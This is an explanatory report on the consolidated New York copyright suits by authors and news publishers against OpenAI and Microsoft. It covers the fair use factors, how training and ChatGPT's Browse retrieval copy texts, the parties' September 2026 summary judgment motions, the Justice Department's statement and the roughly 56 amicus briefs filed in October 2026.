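# The October 2026 amicus briefs against OpenAI's fair use defense in the New York copyright litigation

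## The lawsuits, the fair use test and what an amicus brief can do

*In re OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* is a group of lawsuits in the federal trial court in Manhattan. Book authors and news publishers accuse OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Microsoft, its investor and partner, of copying their work without permission to build and run AI products. The companies answer that any copying was fair use, a defense in US copyright law that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Judge Sidney Stein must decide whether they may rely on that defense. In October 2026, dozens of companies, associations, scholars and artists sent him amicus briefs, which are written arguments from people who are not parties to a case. Many of them urged him to reject the defense.

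### Who is suing

The Authors Guild, a writers' organization, and a group of well-known authors first sued OpenAI in September 2023. According to OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), the plaintiffs in the book cases are the Guild, some related entities and thirteen authors, including John Grisham, Jodi Picoult and George R.R. Martin. The cases cover 212 books, most of them fiction. The thirteen authors want to represent a class of all the authors whose books the companies copied in the same way. Stein had not certified that class by late November 2026, according to *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Kang, 2026). Kang wrote it for Authors Alliance, a group that filed a brief supporting OpenAI.

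The New York Times sued both companies on December 27, 2023. The New York Daily News and seven other newspapers, including the Chicago Tribune and the Denver Post, followed on April 30, 2024. The Center for Investigative Reporting, the nonprofit behind *Mother Jones* and *Reveal*, sued that June. The Intercept, an online news outlet, also sued in 2024. It initially accused OpenAI of removing details such as author, title and copyright notice from its articles, which the Digital Millennium Copyright Act restricts, but not of copyright infringement. Ziff Davis, a digital media publisher, was the last to sue, in 2025.

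By then twelve suits were pending, four in northern California and eight in New York. OpenAI asked the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation, a group of federal judges who can gather related cases before one court, to move them all to California. Most of the plaintiffs opposed combining them. The panel's *Transfer Order* (2025), dated April 3, sent the suits to Stein in New York, who already had six of them. The panel did so mainly because every suit would need the same documents and the same witnesses on how OpenAI trained its models. Stein's *Case Management Order No. 1* (2025) lists the twelve suits but not Ziff Davis's, which joined afterwards.

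The suits are combined only for the work before trial. Each keeps its own plaintiffs and claims, and OpenAI has filed one summary judgment brief against the authors and another against the publishers. A ruling on novels would not necessarily decide the claims over news articles.

By the end of 2025, Stein had narrowed the cases without ruling on fair use. In the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Opinion* (2025), issued in April, he let the Times and Daily News plaintiffs pursue claims over copying from 2019 and 2020, despite OpenAI's objection that they had sued too late. He also dismissed the Center's claim that ChatGPT's abridgments of its articles were infringing, because they were not similar enough to the originals in anything copyright protects. That ruling left open whether the companies could lawfully make the copies behind the abridgments. In October he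 refused to strike the authors' claims over downloads from pirate libraries, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Can't Shake Download Claims in Books Copyright Suit* (2025) recounts. In December, in *Opinion & Order*, Stein (2025) dismissed part of Ziff Davis's case, including a claim based on robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner asks automated visitors to stay away from certain pages. Ziff Davis had argued that ignoring the file amounted to breaking a lock, but Stein called such directives "merely requests," in a line that Kang quotes.

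### The four factors and the judge's task

Congress wrote the fair use test into section 107 of the Copyright Act, under the heading *Limitations on exclusive rights*. The section opens with examples of purposes that may qualify (criticism, news reporting, teaching and research are on the list) and then directs courts to consider four factors:

1. The purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial or for nonprofit education. Here courts ask whether the use is transformative, that is, whether it has a further purpose or a different character from the original or merely takes the original's place.
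2. The nature of the copyrighted work. Novels are highly expressive and get stronger protection; news reports carry more facts, which nobody owns.
3. The amount and importance of the part that the defendant used, compared with the whole work.
4. The effect of the use on the potential market for the work, or on its value.

Courts have no formula for weighing these factors. The Supreme Court held in *Google v. Oracle* (2021) that the list is not exhaustive and that some factors may matter more than others, depending on the case. Most of the argument in the OpenAI litigation concerns factors one and four, and the parties disagree even about what belongs in factor four. *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025), a U.S. Copyright Office study of AI training, divides the possible harms into lost sales, lost licensing opportunities and market dilution. Lost sales are the familiar harm,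 in which a reader uses the copy instead of buying the original. Licensing opportunities are lost when the owner would have sold permission for the use and now cannot. Market dilution, the newest theory, is the harm from large numbers of AI-made works that compete with human works without copying from them.

A summary of the fair use test can sound neutral and still favor one side on market dilution. *The Open Questions in U.S. Generative AI Copyright Litigation* (Dunning and Bepko, 2026) describes the inquiry as whether a use is transformative or "merely usurps the market for the original by reproducing its protected expression." That wording excludes dilution, because a diluting work does not reproduce the original's protected expression.

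A defendant who claims fair use has to prove it. OpenAI accepts this, citing the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, whose decisions bind Stein. But it adds that, under the same court's decisions, the copyright owner must first identify a legally protected market that the use has harmed.

Stein is being asked to decide without a trial. Under Rule 56 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge grants summary judgment when there is "no genuine dispute as to any material fact" and the law favors the side that asked for it. A dispute is genuine if a reasonable jury could find for the other side on the evidence, and a fact is material only if it could change the outcome under the law.

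Suppose a publisher's economist testifies that the publisher lost readers to ChatGPT, and OpenAI's economist testifies that it did not. If both have a sound basis, Stein cannot choose between them, because that is a jury's job. But he could hold that this kind of loss does not count under factor four, perhaps because ChatGPT gave those readers facts and not the publisher's wording. The disagreement would then no longer be material, and he could rule for OpenAI on that point without resolving it. Much of the companies' argument works this way, so which harms count is as important as who suffered them. This approach suits fair use fairly well, because the Supreme Court treats the final question as mainly legal, even though it depends on facts.

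### What the companies do with a text

"Using copyrighted works for AI" covers at least four different acts, and a judge could find one of them fair and another not.

The earliest is acquisition, which means obtaining the text. OpenAI says it trained its GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models on compilations of books from Library Genesis, a shadow library (a website that distributes pirated books and papers). For the later models in the case, it says it used other material from the open web, including a filtered version of Common Crawl, a nonprofit's public collection of billions of web pages. Building such a collection involves copying each work more than once. The Copyright Office describes developers downloading works, moving them between storage systems, converting their formats and making filtered subsets.

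Training comes next. OpenAI's staff remove duplicates, turn the words into numbers and cut the text into excerpts. The model itself begins as a very large set of random numbers, its parameters. Software then repeats a short cycle:

1. It feeds the model an excerpt that breaks off, such as "drink red wine with."
2. The model uses its parameters to assign a probability to each possible next word. In OpenAI's illustration "chicken" gets 35 percent and "beef" 20 percent.
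3. The software compares these guesses with the word that actually follows in the source.
4. It adjusts the parameters slightly, so that the next guess will be better.

After millions of rounds, the parameters capture grammar, common facts and much else. OpenAI calls this stage pretraining, but Stein's April 2025 opinion uses that word for the earlier collection of data. Further training then teaches the model to hold a conversation and refuse some requests.

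Training also involves copying. According to the Copyright Office, developers first copy the whole dataset to fast storage, and the computers then hold works, or large parts of them, in memory for a time as they pass them to the model in batches. Whether the finished model also contains copies is a harder question. OpenAI says that the model does not store any particular excerpt, but acknowledges that a passage repeated often in the data can leave a strong enough trace for the model to reproduce it word for word. Researchers call the trace memorization and the reproduction regurgitation. The Copyright Office reasons that if a model produces a near-exact copy of a text that the user did not supply, the text must exist in some form in the model's parameters. OpenAI's countermeasures include removing repeated passages before training, training the model to refuse requests for copyrighted text,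 and filtering answers against passages known to be at risk of regurgitation.

A model relying only on its training cannot answer questions about events after its training data ends. Retrieval addresses this by fetching web pages or stored articles when a user asks a question and giving passages from them to the model. The plaintiffs call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, while OpenAI calls its own service Browse. A separate brief under the same title, OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) in the news cases, describes the process in enough detail to trace how the system handles a question such as what The New York Times reported about Gustavo Dudamel's appointment at the New York Philharmonic.

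1. ChatGPT rewrites the question as a search query and adds context, such as a date. Nobody has copied the article for this user yet.
2. Microsoft's search engine, Bing, receives the query and returns a list of results, each with a short snippet of the page. The snippet is the first copy to reach OpenAI. Bing can supply it because search engines copy pages into an index ahead of time.
3. OpenAI's software picks the results that look useful and requests those pages from the publishers' websites. The Times's server sends the page back, and OpenAI now has a second copy, this time of the page's content.
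4. Browse selects an excerpt that bears on the question and passes it to the model along with the user's words. That excerpt is a third copy. The user never sees it.
5. The model writes an answer, drawing on excerpts from several sites, and the user gets it with links. If the answer repeats the article's own sentences, those sentences are a fourth copy, and the only one on the user's screen. OpenAI says the model limits how many words from any one source can appear.

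Not every search goes through all the steps. By OpenAI's count, more than 96 percent of the copies that the news plaintiffs attribute to Browse are only the Bing snippets from step two, with no later request to the publisher's site. That figure comes from a party to the case, but it shows why a count of copies is of little use without specifying which copies are included.

None of these five steps changes the model's parameters. Browse fetches an article because it answers the user's question, and that article may be only an hour old, whereas training uses articles that may be decades old as a small part of a much larger body of text. OpenAI describes this copying as separate from pretraining. The Copyright Office also treats retrieval separately, according to Sidley's *Generative AI Meets Copyright Scrutiny*. Mondaq's *Copyright Office Stakes Out Position on Use of Works for AI Training*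 reports the Office's view that retrieval may be infringement on its face, meaning before a court considers any defense.

The last act is producing the answer. An answer that reproduces protected expression can infringe however the model obtained the material, and the copying that led to a lawful answer can still be in dispute. Most of the confusion in public argument about the case comes from treating the legality of the answer and the legality of the earlier copying as one question.

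### What an amicus brief can do

*Amicus curiae* is Latin for "friend of the court," though whoever files an amicus brief usually wants one side to win. Mondaq's *Tips for District Court Amicus Brief Success* reports that these briefs appear in 90 percent of the cases the Supreme Court decides on the merits, but in only 1 to 2 percent of cases in the federal appeals courts. They are even rarer in trial courts. The civil rules for those courts do not mention amicus briefs, so an outsider has to ask the judge's permission to file one. The judge has broad discretion to give or refuse it, as another order from the Manhattan court, in *Automobile Club of New York, Inc. et al v. The Port Authority*, explains.

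Some judges accept amicus briefs sparingly. Burroughs (2025), in *Electronic Order*, rejected a request to file one in April 2025, reasoning that where the parties have not all consented, a trial judge should "go slow" unless the outsider has a special interest or the lawyers in the case need help. In Stein's own courthouse, Rakoff (2011), in *Picard v. Greiff*, wrote that an amicus need not be disinterested, but that a judge may consider partiality when deciding whether to accept the brief. Stein, by contrast, approved the filing of 56 briefs on November 6, 2026, according to Hendrix (2026), in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*. The federal government did not need his permission to file in support of OpenAI, because the Department of Justice relied on a statute that lets it state the interests of the United States in any pending suit.

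Stein does not have to act on an amicus brief he allows to be filed. He may adopt its reasoning, cite it in passing, or never mention it, all without explaining his choice.

An amicus brief is weakest on facts. On summary judgment, the parties must support what they say happened with material in the record, such as documents, sworn declarations and testimony. An amicus brief is a lawyer's argument. If a trade association wrote in its brief that its members had lost a third of their visitors since ChatGPT appeared, Stein could not treat the figure as proof that ChatGPT harmed The Times. Nobody would have sworn to the number, OpenAI's lawyers would have had no chance to question whoever calculated it, and the association's members may not include the publishers who are suing. The same figure would be evidence if The Times's own expert had put it into the record and defended the method under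 questioning.

Judicial notice offers a narrow way around this. A judge may accept, without formal proof, a fact that nobody can reasonably dispute, and an amicus can point to one. But judicial notice tends to help the side requesting it less than that side hopes. In the April 2025 opinion, Stein took notice of a 2020 Times article about GPT-3, which OpenAI had offered to show that the newspaper should have known about the copying years before it sued. He accepted that the article existed, but not that it had put The Times on notice of the copying.

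On questions of law, however, an amicus needs only a good argument, not evidence. It can point Stein to a precedent the parties overlooked, or explain how a rule written for chatbots would work in music or film. It can also describe how an industry buys and sells permissions. This cannot prove what any plaintiff lost, but it may affect whether Stein thinks factor four should cover that kind of loss.

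## What the September 2026 motions ask the judge to decide

OpenAI, Microsoft, the book plaintiffs and the news plaintiffs all asked Judge Stein for summary judgment on September 4, 2026. They disagree about the law and about which acts he should judge together. OpenAI treats downloading a book and training on it as one act, and whatever ChatGPT later writes as a separate matter. Training looks harmless if that later writing doesn't count. The book plaintiffs want Stein to count ChatGPT's ability to write books against the training, and to judge the downloading on its own, which would make downloading from a pirate site look like plain piracy.

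Both sides repeatedly argue over three earlier decisions. In *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), usually called *Google Books*, the Second Circuit let Google scan millions of books to build a search tool that showed users short snippets. In 2025, two federal trial judges in California, whose rulings do not bind Stein, found that training on books was highly transformative. Judge William Alsup rejected the dilution theory in *Bartz v. Anthropic* but would not excuse the pirated copies Anthropic had gathered into a library. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta* but wrote that dilution could defeat fair use in a case with better evidence.

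### OpenAI's motion in the book cases

In its motion in the book cases (docket number ECF 1720), OpenAI asks Stein to rule that any training of its models on the 212 books was fair use as a matter of law. For this motion only, OpenAI does not dispute that it trained on at least one of the books. The motion covers seven models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o mini, and OpenAI's newer models are not at issue.

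On factor one, OpenAI argues that the authors wrote for people to read, while it wanted the statistical patterns of language. As evidence, it points to its main measure of the models during training, which was how well they predicted text they had never seen. That measure rewards general ability, not recall. The authors respond that, according to an internal OpenAI presentation, the training objective makes models "want to regurgitate" their training text. Both descriptions can be accurate, because each training step rewards the model for predicting the exact next word, and OpenAI then checks whether the skill carries over to new text.

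OpenAI also relies on evidence that users rarely see the authors' words. Its expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations and found 14 instances of verbatim or nearly verbatim text from the books, all but two of them 32 words or shorter. The authors searched a larger, overlapping set of 108 million conversations and found 31 instances. Their expert then tried to extract the text with more than 5.3 million prompts, almost all of which gave the model a passage and told it to continue. By OpenAI's count, about 28,000 of those attempts (0.53 percent) worked. The longest result was 1,899 words of *A Game of Thrones*, about 0.6 percent of the novel.

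The conversation logs are good evidence that ChatGPT does not replace the books for ordinary readers. Judging by the forced extractions, the models retain some of the authors' prose, but that is a separate point.

OpenAI admits downloading books from Library Genesis but says it did so only to train GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. It therefore wants the judge to treat the downloads as having the same purpose as the training, just as Google's scanning had the same purpose as its search tool. It says *Bartz* is different because Anthropic was building a general-purpose library.

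OpenAI gives Stein a legal argument and a factual one on factor four. The legal argument is that copyright protects authors only from losses caused by copying their expression. On that view, competition from AI-written novels would be irrelevant, however many there were. Lost license fees would also be irrelevant, because nobody needs permission for a use that is otherwise fair.

OpenAI says that even if Stein rejects that argument, the evidence shows no harm. Its economist, Gregory Leonard, found no systematic fall in the books' sales trends after OpenAI launched its products. He also compared more than 100 of the books with a control group that OpenAI had not trained on, and found no significant difference. OpenAI says the authors produced no empirical study of their own.

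Leonard's comparison with the control group is weak evidence against dilution. It tests whether being in the training data reduced a book's sales. A flood of AI novels would also hurt sales of books outside the training data, so sales in both groups could fall together. His study of sales over time avoids this problem, but it covers famous authors. Chhabria thought such authors were unlikely to lose many readers to AI-generated books, and the thirteen plaintiffs want to represent many others who are less well known.

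OpenAI leaves aside whether particular ChatGPT answers copy too much of a book. It says the court would have to examine separately any answer the authors challenge on that ground. Stein could rule for OpenAI on training without resolving any such claim.

In its own motion in the book cases, Microsoft (2026) also argues that training is fair use as a matter of law and that the authors struggled to find evidence of the harms they feared. In the news cases, it seeks judgment on every claim The Times and the Daily News plaintiffs make against it, according to PPC Land (2026), a marketing trade publication.

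### OpenAI's motion in the news cases

In its other brief, OpenAI asks Stein to hold that training on news articles was fair use, that Browse was either fair use or impliedly licensed, and that the publishers' claim under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act fails. The brief is labeled the "Defendants'" memorandum on its cover page, although Microsoft filed separately.

OpenAI defends training with the same argument as in the book cases, and adds that news is mostly fact and that much of this news is old. The publishers assert rights in more than 10.8 million works, but OpenAI says the publishers' own experts trace only 6.3 million of them to training, PPC Land reports. More than 95 percent of the Times articles appeared before OpenAI existed, and two-thirds appeared before 1981. The works at issue include a television schedule for the 1976 Winter Olympics. OpenAI argues that someone who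 learned a fact from an old article through ChatGPT would still want today's newspaper.

The regurgitation figures are again small. OpenAI's expert found 24 verbatim passages in 20 million conversations. Experts for The Times, the Daily News plaintiffs and Ziff Davis used more than 250 million prompts to extract articles from the models, including some the public cannot use. OpenAI says they recovered parts of fewer than 2.6 percent of those publishers' works, and on average under 4.4 percent of each affected article. It compares this with *Google Books*, where the plaintiffs lost even though their experts pieced together 16 percent of a book from snippets.

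On market harm, OpenAI relies on another economist, Avi Goldfarb. He studied whether individual people visited the publishers' websites less after starting to use ChatGPT, and found no effect. He lacked the data to do this for The Intercept and the Center for Investigative Reporting, so he looked at their overall traffic and found no effect there either. OpenAI says the publishers' experts criticized his work without offering an analysis of their own. It adds that The Times has record revenue and passed its goal of 12 million subscribers in 2025. The revenue figures are weaker evidence than Goldfarb's study, because a growing newspaper can still have lost readers to ChatGPT.

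OpenAI defends Browse separately, because it cannot say, as it can of training, that no single article mattered much. It argues instead that Browse copies pages only to extract facts from them. In *Google Books*, the Second Circuit accepted that a snippet might cost an author a sale by supplying a historical fact, but held that such a loss generally does not count against fair use. OpenAI's argument is easy to accept for a museum's opening hours, one of its own examples, but harder to apply to a long feature, because a summary might borrow the reporter's structure and phrasing as well as the facts. Whether it does depends on the particular answer, and OpenAI again asks Stein not to rule on infringement by particular answers.

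As a fallback, OpenAI argues that the publishers consented. In March 2023 it announced the name of the software agent that Browse used and explained how to block it through robots.txt. Times employees discussed the announcement on April 1 but did not block the agent for nearly a year. OpenAI argues that this conduct created an implied license, which is permission that a court infers from an owner's conduct. Such a license would cover only the copies made before each publisher blocked the agent. In *Associated Press v. Meltwater* (2013), another judge in Manhattan rejected a similar argument from a news-monitoring service. OpenAI says that case differs because the defendant offered no expert testimony on how robots.txt works.

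Stein has already held, in Ziff Davis's case, that a robots.txt file is only a request. OpenAI now wants him to treat a publisher's failure to make that request as consent. The two positions do not strictly conflict, but a publisher could fairly complain that the file seems to matter only when it contains no request.

In the remaining claim, the publishers say OpenAI removed bylines, titles and copyright notices while preparing web pages for training. OpenAI answers that its scripts kept the readable text and discarded everything else, without singling out copyright details. It also argues that if training was fair use, the removal could not have helped anyone infringe. That would make the claim depend largely on the fair use ruling.

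### The book plaintiffs' motion

The authors filed their request as Class Plaintiffs' *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), ECF 1881. It concerns 194 books, somewhat fewer than OpenAI counts, and it seeks five rulings:

1. The companies copied the books, which is infringement unless a defense applies.
2. OpenAI's downloads from Library Genesis, and from another source that the public version conceals, were not fair use.
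3. Copying the books to train models was not fair use.
4. Distributing copies of the books was not fair use either. Redactions hide most of the details.
5. Microsoft is vicariously liable for OpenAI's infringement, because it had the power to supervise OpenAI and a direct financial interest in what it did.

The authors also accuse Microsoft of contributing to the infringement, but they leave that claim for trial because it depends on disputed facts. OpenAI objects that the authors' complaint never included the distribution claim. Authors Guild (2026) describes the companies as trading books "between them as currency."

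The evidence on downloading is fairly detailed despite the redactions. An OpenAI employee downloaded books from Library Genesis in October and November 2018, and two colleagues later obtained more through file-sharing software. According to Class Plaintiffs, staff knew the site was illegal. OpenAI had called the collections "Libgen1" and "Libgen2" but renamed them "Books1" and "Books2" when it published its GPT-3 research paper. It deleted the files in the summer of 2022 because of legal concerns.

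The authors argue that this conduct should be judged by the download alone, because a company that takes a free copy of a book it could have bought has replaced a sale, whatever it does with the copy afterwards. They also say OpenAI used the books for more than training. OpenAI says training was its only purpose and that nobody disputes this. The disagreement matters only if Stein accepts that a good enough purpose can excuse a pirated copy. If he does, he may have to decide whether the evidence of other uses is strong enough to go to a jury.

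On training, the authors try to show that OpenAI built its model to compete with them, the kind of evidence Chhabria found missing in *Kadrey*. They say OpenAI's policy director, Jack Clark, acknowledged in May 2020 that AI-written books could substitute for authors' work. They also quote a 2025 tweet in which Tarun Gogineni, who led OpenAI's work on writing quality, called it his "research mission" to get GPT models to finish George R.R. Martin's series. Martin had sued OpenAI almost two years earlier.

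The tweet is embarrassing but probably not the best evidence of why OpenAI copied the books. Gogineni joined in 2022, after OpenAI had downloaded from Library Genesis, and wrote the tweet after the company had released every model in the case. Clark's remark came closer to the relevant time, just before the release of GPT-3. The authors cite other internal documents on the same point, but redactions prevent outsiders from assessing them.

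Their other argument on training is that OpenAI did not need their novels. In *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023), a dispute over Warhol's use of a photograph of Prince, the Supreme Court asked what justified copying that particular photograph. The authors say OpenAI has no such justification for copying their novels, because the companies acknowledge that they could have built a working general-purpose model without them. For this motion, the authors accept that OpenAI needed a huge amount of text but deny that it had to include *A Game of Thrones*.

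OpenAI's own argument about licensing helps them somewhat here. OpenAI says any one book is such a tiny part of the training data that negotiating a license would cost more than the book is worth, and a book that contributes so little is hard to call necessary. But the same is true of almost every book in the collection, and OpenAI could not have omitted every one. Alsup reasoned in *Bartz* that if Anthropic needed a very large number of works, using any one was about as reasonable as using the next.

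The authors argue that OpenAI did not need their books, but also that it wanted them because good prose made its models better writers. They reconcile the two arguments by saying that the books were useful for competing with authors and unnecessary for everything else that makes ChatGPT valuable.

On factor four, the plaintiffs claim both dilution and lost license fees. They support the license fee claim with more than 120 public agreements between AI companies and content providers, and the dilution claim with academic studies and marketplace data on AI-generated books, though the main figures are redacted in the public version. They also deny that they need a sales study to match Leonard's. OpenAI has the burden of proof, and in *Hachette v. Internet Archive* (2024), a case about free digital copies of library books, the Second Circuit allowed courts to infer market harm by logic where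 numbers were lacking. One of the harder questions in the case is whether that reasoning extends to new books written by a machine, because a free copy of a novel is an obvious substitute for it, while a different novel is a substitute only to some degree and for some readers.

### The news plaintiffs' motion

The publishers' 92-page brief divides the companies' conduct into five stages. PPC Land lists them as acquisition, training, grounding (retrieval), outputs and a fifth that is redacted in the public version. The publishers want Stein to find the companies liable and reject their fair use defense. They also want him to rule that statutory damages, which a court can award without proof of actual losses, should be counted per article rather than per newspaper issue. That could greatly affect the total, since millions of articles are at stake.

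For now, the publishers seek judgment on their grounding and output claims only against Microsoft. On July 9, 2026, News Plaintiffs (2026) asked the court to penalize OpenAI for allegedly misrepresenting its ability to search its training data. Their lawyers make the same accusation about records of ChatGPT's answers, as The New York Times (2026) reported. The publishers say they cannot properly seek judgment on OpenAI's retrieval and outputs until the court rules on the request for penalties. OpenAI has asked Stein to clear Browse now. He could refuse, but the publishers have not yet asked him to hold that Browse infringes, as they have with Microsoft's Copilot.

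The plaintiffs have also limited which articles they want judgment on, which is a sensible way to avoid arguing over millions of articles one by one. For The Times and the Daily News plaintiffs, an article qualifies only if at least 80 percent of its three-word sequences appear in the companies' copy and the two texts share a run of 16 words. Ziff Davis uses a different test. Weaker matches would go to a jury even if the plaintiffs won everything they asked for in the motions.

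One of the datasets OpenAI obtained was a collection of more than 1.8 million Times articles from 1987 to 2007, whose license allowed only noncommercial linguistic education, research and technology development.

To show that chatbots replace visits to news sites, the publishers quote Microsoft's lead lawyer, who said chatbots have the advantage of being "actually designed to answer your question" (quoted in MLex's *News publishers move for judgment against Microsoft, OpenAI in US copyright case*, 2026). Microsoft's internal records also show that users click through to the publishers' sites less often from Copilot than from ordinary Bing search, although the brief redacts the figures. This evidence concerns Microsoft's product, so it does not directly answer Goldfarb's finding about ChatGPT.

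The publishers add a dilution argument. They calculate that generating one million 500-word articles at OpenAI's published prices would cost about $6,800, or less than a cent each, which shows how cheaply someone could flood the market. The calculation doesn't measure how many readers would choose such articles over the publishers' own.

### The Justice Department's statement

Three days before the parties filed, the U.S. Department of Justice sided with OpenAI on training in its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026). It focuses on The Times and OpenAI but says its legal arguments apply similarly to the authors and the other parties.

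The Department's argument starts from the rule that a court must examine each use of a work separately. For instance, the Supreme Court allowed people to record television programs to watch at home, but warned that selling the recordings might be different. The Department reasons that copying an article to train a model shows nothing to the public, so the copy cannot replace the article in the market. If ChatGPT later reproduces part of the article, the publisher can challenge that output. The law professor Matthew Sag identified this separation of training from outputs as the basis of the Department's conclusion.

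The Department relies on the same separation to reject dilution. It says Chhabria merged training and outputs into one continuous use, and then counted competition from works that share only a genre with the originals. In its view, a work that copies no protected expression cannot cause the kind of harm that factor four covers. The Department gives the example of Joan Didion, who as a teenager typed out Ernest Hemingway's stories to learn how the sentences worked. It argues that, by Chhabria's logic, she would have owed Hemingway for everything she published afterwards. The comparison is a good one for learning from a copy, but Didion could not produce a million competing books, and scale was central to Chhabria's concern.

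Judging each use separately does not always help OpenAI. The authors cite the same rule and the same Supreme Court decision to argue that Stein must judge the Library Genesis downloads apart from the training. The Department treats acquisition as a distinct stage that may raise its own legal questions, and it defends neither the downloads nor Browse.

The government's policy argument concerns national security and competition. The Department says that AI can help analyze intelligence and improve weapons, and that legal obstacles to developing it would benefit foreign adversaries. It also warns that only the largest technology companies might be able to afford license fees, much of which would go to established media companies. But it takes no position on whether paid licensing is feasible.

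National security doesn't fit easily into the fair use test. The Supreme Court allows judges to consider the public benefits of copying under factor four, but it has told them to ask whether those benefits relate to copyright's concern with creative expression. The Department's examples of people using AI to write stories and edit articles are more relevant to that question than its examples about weapons.

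The statement does not bind Stein, because the law that lets the U.S. Department of Justice file it only gives the government a chance to be heard. In 2025, the Copyright Office, another part of the federal government, had endorsed a form of the dilution theory. The Department tells Stein that he owes the Office's view no deference, citing a 2024 Supreme Court decision that judges must interpret statutes for themselves. Under the same principle, he doesn't owe deference to the Department's view either. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2026) calls the Office's analysis more cautious and fact-specific than the Department's.

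### Where the case stands

The original schedule called for opposition briefs in early October and replies in early November, according to Authors Guild, but the news plaintiffs and OpenAI filed their oppositions on October 23. In 76 pages, the publishers argued that neither training nor retrieval was fair use and that they had given no implied license, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026). In its opposition to the publishers' motion, OpenAI again relied on the 24 verbatim passages in 20 million conversations, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026).

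The parties in the book cases had finished their briefs by November 24, according to the Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026). Stein had not yet scheduled a hearing or ruled on fair use.

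## Who filed, on which side, and how the briefs were counted

The court set rules for amicus briefs on August 7, 2026, four weeks before the parties filed their motions. Its order (ECF 1663), which it modified on September 24 (ECF 2049), limited each brief to 6,000 words and required would-be amici to ask for permission by motion.

Amici sent their requests to Judge Stein by letter, with the finished brief attached. *Wikimedia asks judge to rule ChatGPT's web retrieval is not fair use* (Rijo, 2026) describes the request made on October 29 by the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia. The foundation's lawyer sent a three-page letter and a 5,831-word brief. Wikimedia did not ask the parties for consent, because the order called for a motion instead.

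To persuade Stein that the brief was worth reading, Wikimedia offered in its letter to explain how a ruling would affect freely licensed work such as its own, and mentioned its experience building machine-learning tools. It also said that neither side had explored the effects of retrieval deeply, and cited a 2015 decision, *U.S. v. Yaroshenko*, for the idea that a good amicus brings "a fresh perspective on an unsettled question of law." Rijo doubts the claim about retrieval, and he has a point, because OpenAI defended Browse separately in its motion.

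Most of the requests arrived between October 28 and October 30, when dozens of groups and individuals filed, according to PayAuthors' *Amicus briefs pile up on summary judgment in the OpenAI cases* (2026). One good reason for the interest, which Sag gives in *My amicus brief in the OpenAI/Microsoft generative AI copyright litigation*, is that Stein's ruling will be the first in the Second Circuit on whether training language models on copyrighted books and articles is fair use, and the first anywhere on news publishers' claims.

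Stein approved 56 briefs on November 6, probably all that were filed, since Kang gives the same total. At the full 6,000 words each, they would total 336,000 words. The parties' final briefs were due the same day, according to Albanese (2026), in *Copyright Infringement Lawsuit Against OpenAI Draws More than 50 (Very Illuminating) Amicus Briefs*. That gave the parties a week after the amicus deadline to respond to the amicus briefs.

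### The counts

An amicus usually declares on the cover of its brief which side it supports. Copyright Alliance (2026), a brief from an organization that represents copyright owners, has a typical cover. It declares support for the "plaintiffs' opposition to defendants' motions for summary judgment." Other amici write "in support of neither party," and a few don't state a position. The published tallies are based at least roughly on these declarations.

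On November 3, Albanese, the editor of the trade publication *Publishing Perspectives*, counted 52 briefs after reading all he could find. He put 26 with the plaintiffs, 18 with the defendants and eight in the middle. The lawyer and blogger Edward Lee had collected 51 by November 2. On November 20, Kang reported 56, with 29 for the plaintiffs, 19 for the defendants and eight for neither. She took those figures from the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group.

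The later count therefore has three more briefs for the plaintiffs and one more for the defendants. The simplest explanation is that four briefs were docketed late or missed in the first count. A few briefs could also have been classified differently in the two counts without changing the totals much, so the eight neutral briefs may not be the same in both.

*Majority of 'In Re: OpenAI...' Amicus Briefs Support Plaintiff Copyright Owners* (Harfield, 2026) was published by the Copyright Alliance on November 3. The Alliance and Albanese both knew of 52 briefs that day, but Albanese counted exactly half of them for the plaintiffs. On the later figures, the plaintiffs have a narrow majority, 29 of 56. Excluding neutral briefs, about 60 percent supported the plaintiffs on either count.

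Most of those who counted the briefs had also filed one. The Copyright Alliance supported the plaintiffs, while the Chamber of Progress and Kang's organization, Authors Alliance, supported the defendants. Lee filed a brief with the law professor Rebecca Tushnet. This overlap matters less than it might, because the Chamber of Progress published a tally in which briefs for the plaintiffs outnumber those for its own side by about three to two. Kang thinks the total number of briefs is probably a record for a copyright case in a trial court.

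### The main filers

Most of the docket numbers below come from the links in Hendrix's article, and the law professors' number comes from PayAuthors. Each number is for the request for permission to file, and the brief is an attachment to that request. Sag's brief, for example, is ECF 2308-1.

| Filer | Declared side | ECF |
|---|---|---|
| Association of American Publishers, with three other publishing and licensing groups | Plaintiffs | 2304 |
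| Digital Content Next (online publishers) | Plaintiffs | 2325 |
| SAG-AFTRA and the Writers Guilds of America West and East (performers' and writers' unions) | Plaintiffs | 2332 |
| Copyright Alliance | Plaintiffs | 2359 |
| News/Media Alliance (news publishers); ProPublica (nonprofit newsroom) | Plaintiffs | 2373 |
| Open Markets Institute (competition think tank) | Plaintiffs | 2377 |
| Recording Industry Association of America and National Music Publishers' Association | Plaintiffs | 2393 |
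| Ashley Judd, actor, among others | Plaintiffs | 2399 |
| Ken Burns, filmmaker, among others | Plaintiffs | 2406 |
| PEN America (writers' free-speech group) | Plaintiffs | 2413 |
| A group of copyright law professors | Plaintiffs | 2420 |
| Joseph Stiglitz, economist, among others | Plaintiffs | 2438 |
| America's Newspapers (newspaper association) | Plaintiffs | 2448 |
| Jim Albrecht, former Google news executive, among others | Plaintiffs | 2452 |
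| WME (talent agency) | Plaintiffs | 2456 |
| Public Knowledge (digital rights group) | Defendants, in part | 2313 |
| Authors Alliance | Defendants | 2328 |
| Engine (startup advocates) and the Developers Alliance | Defendants | 2335 |
| American Library Association, Association of Research Libraries, American Council of the Blind and two technology trade groups | Defendants | 2384 |
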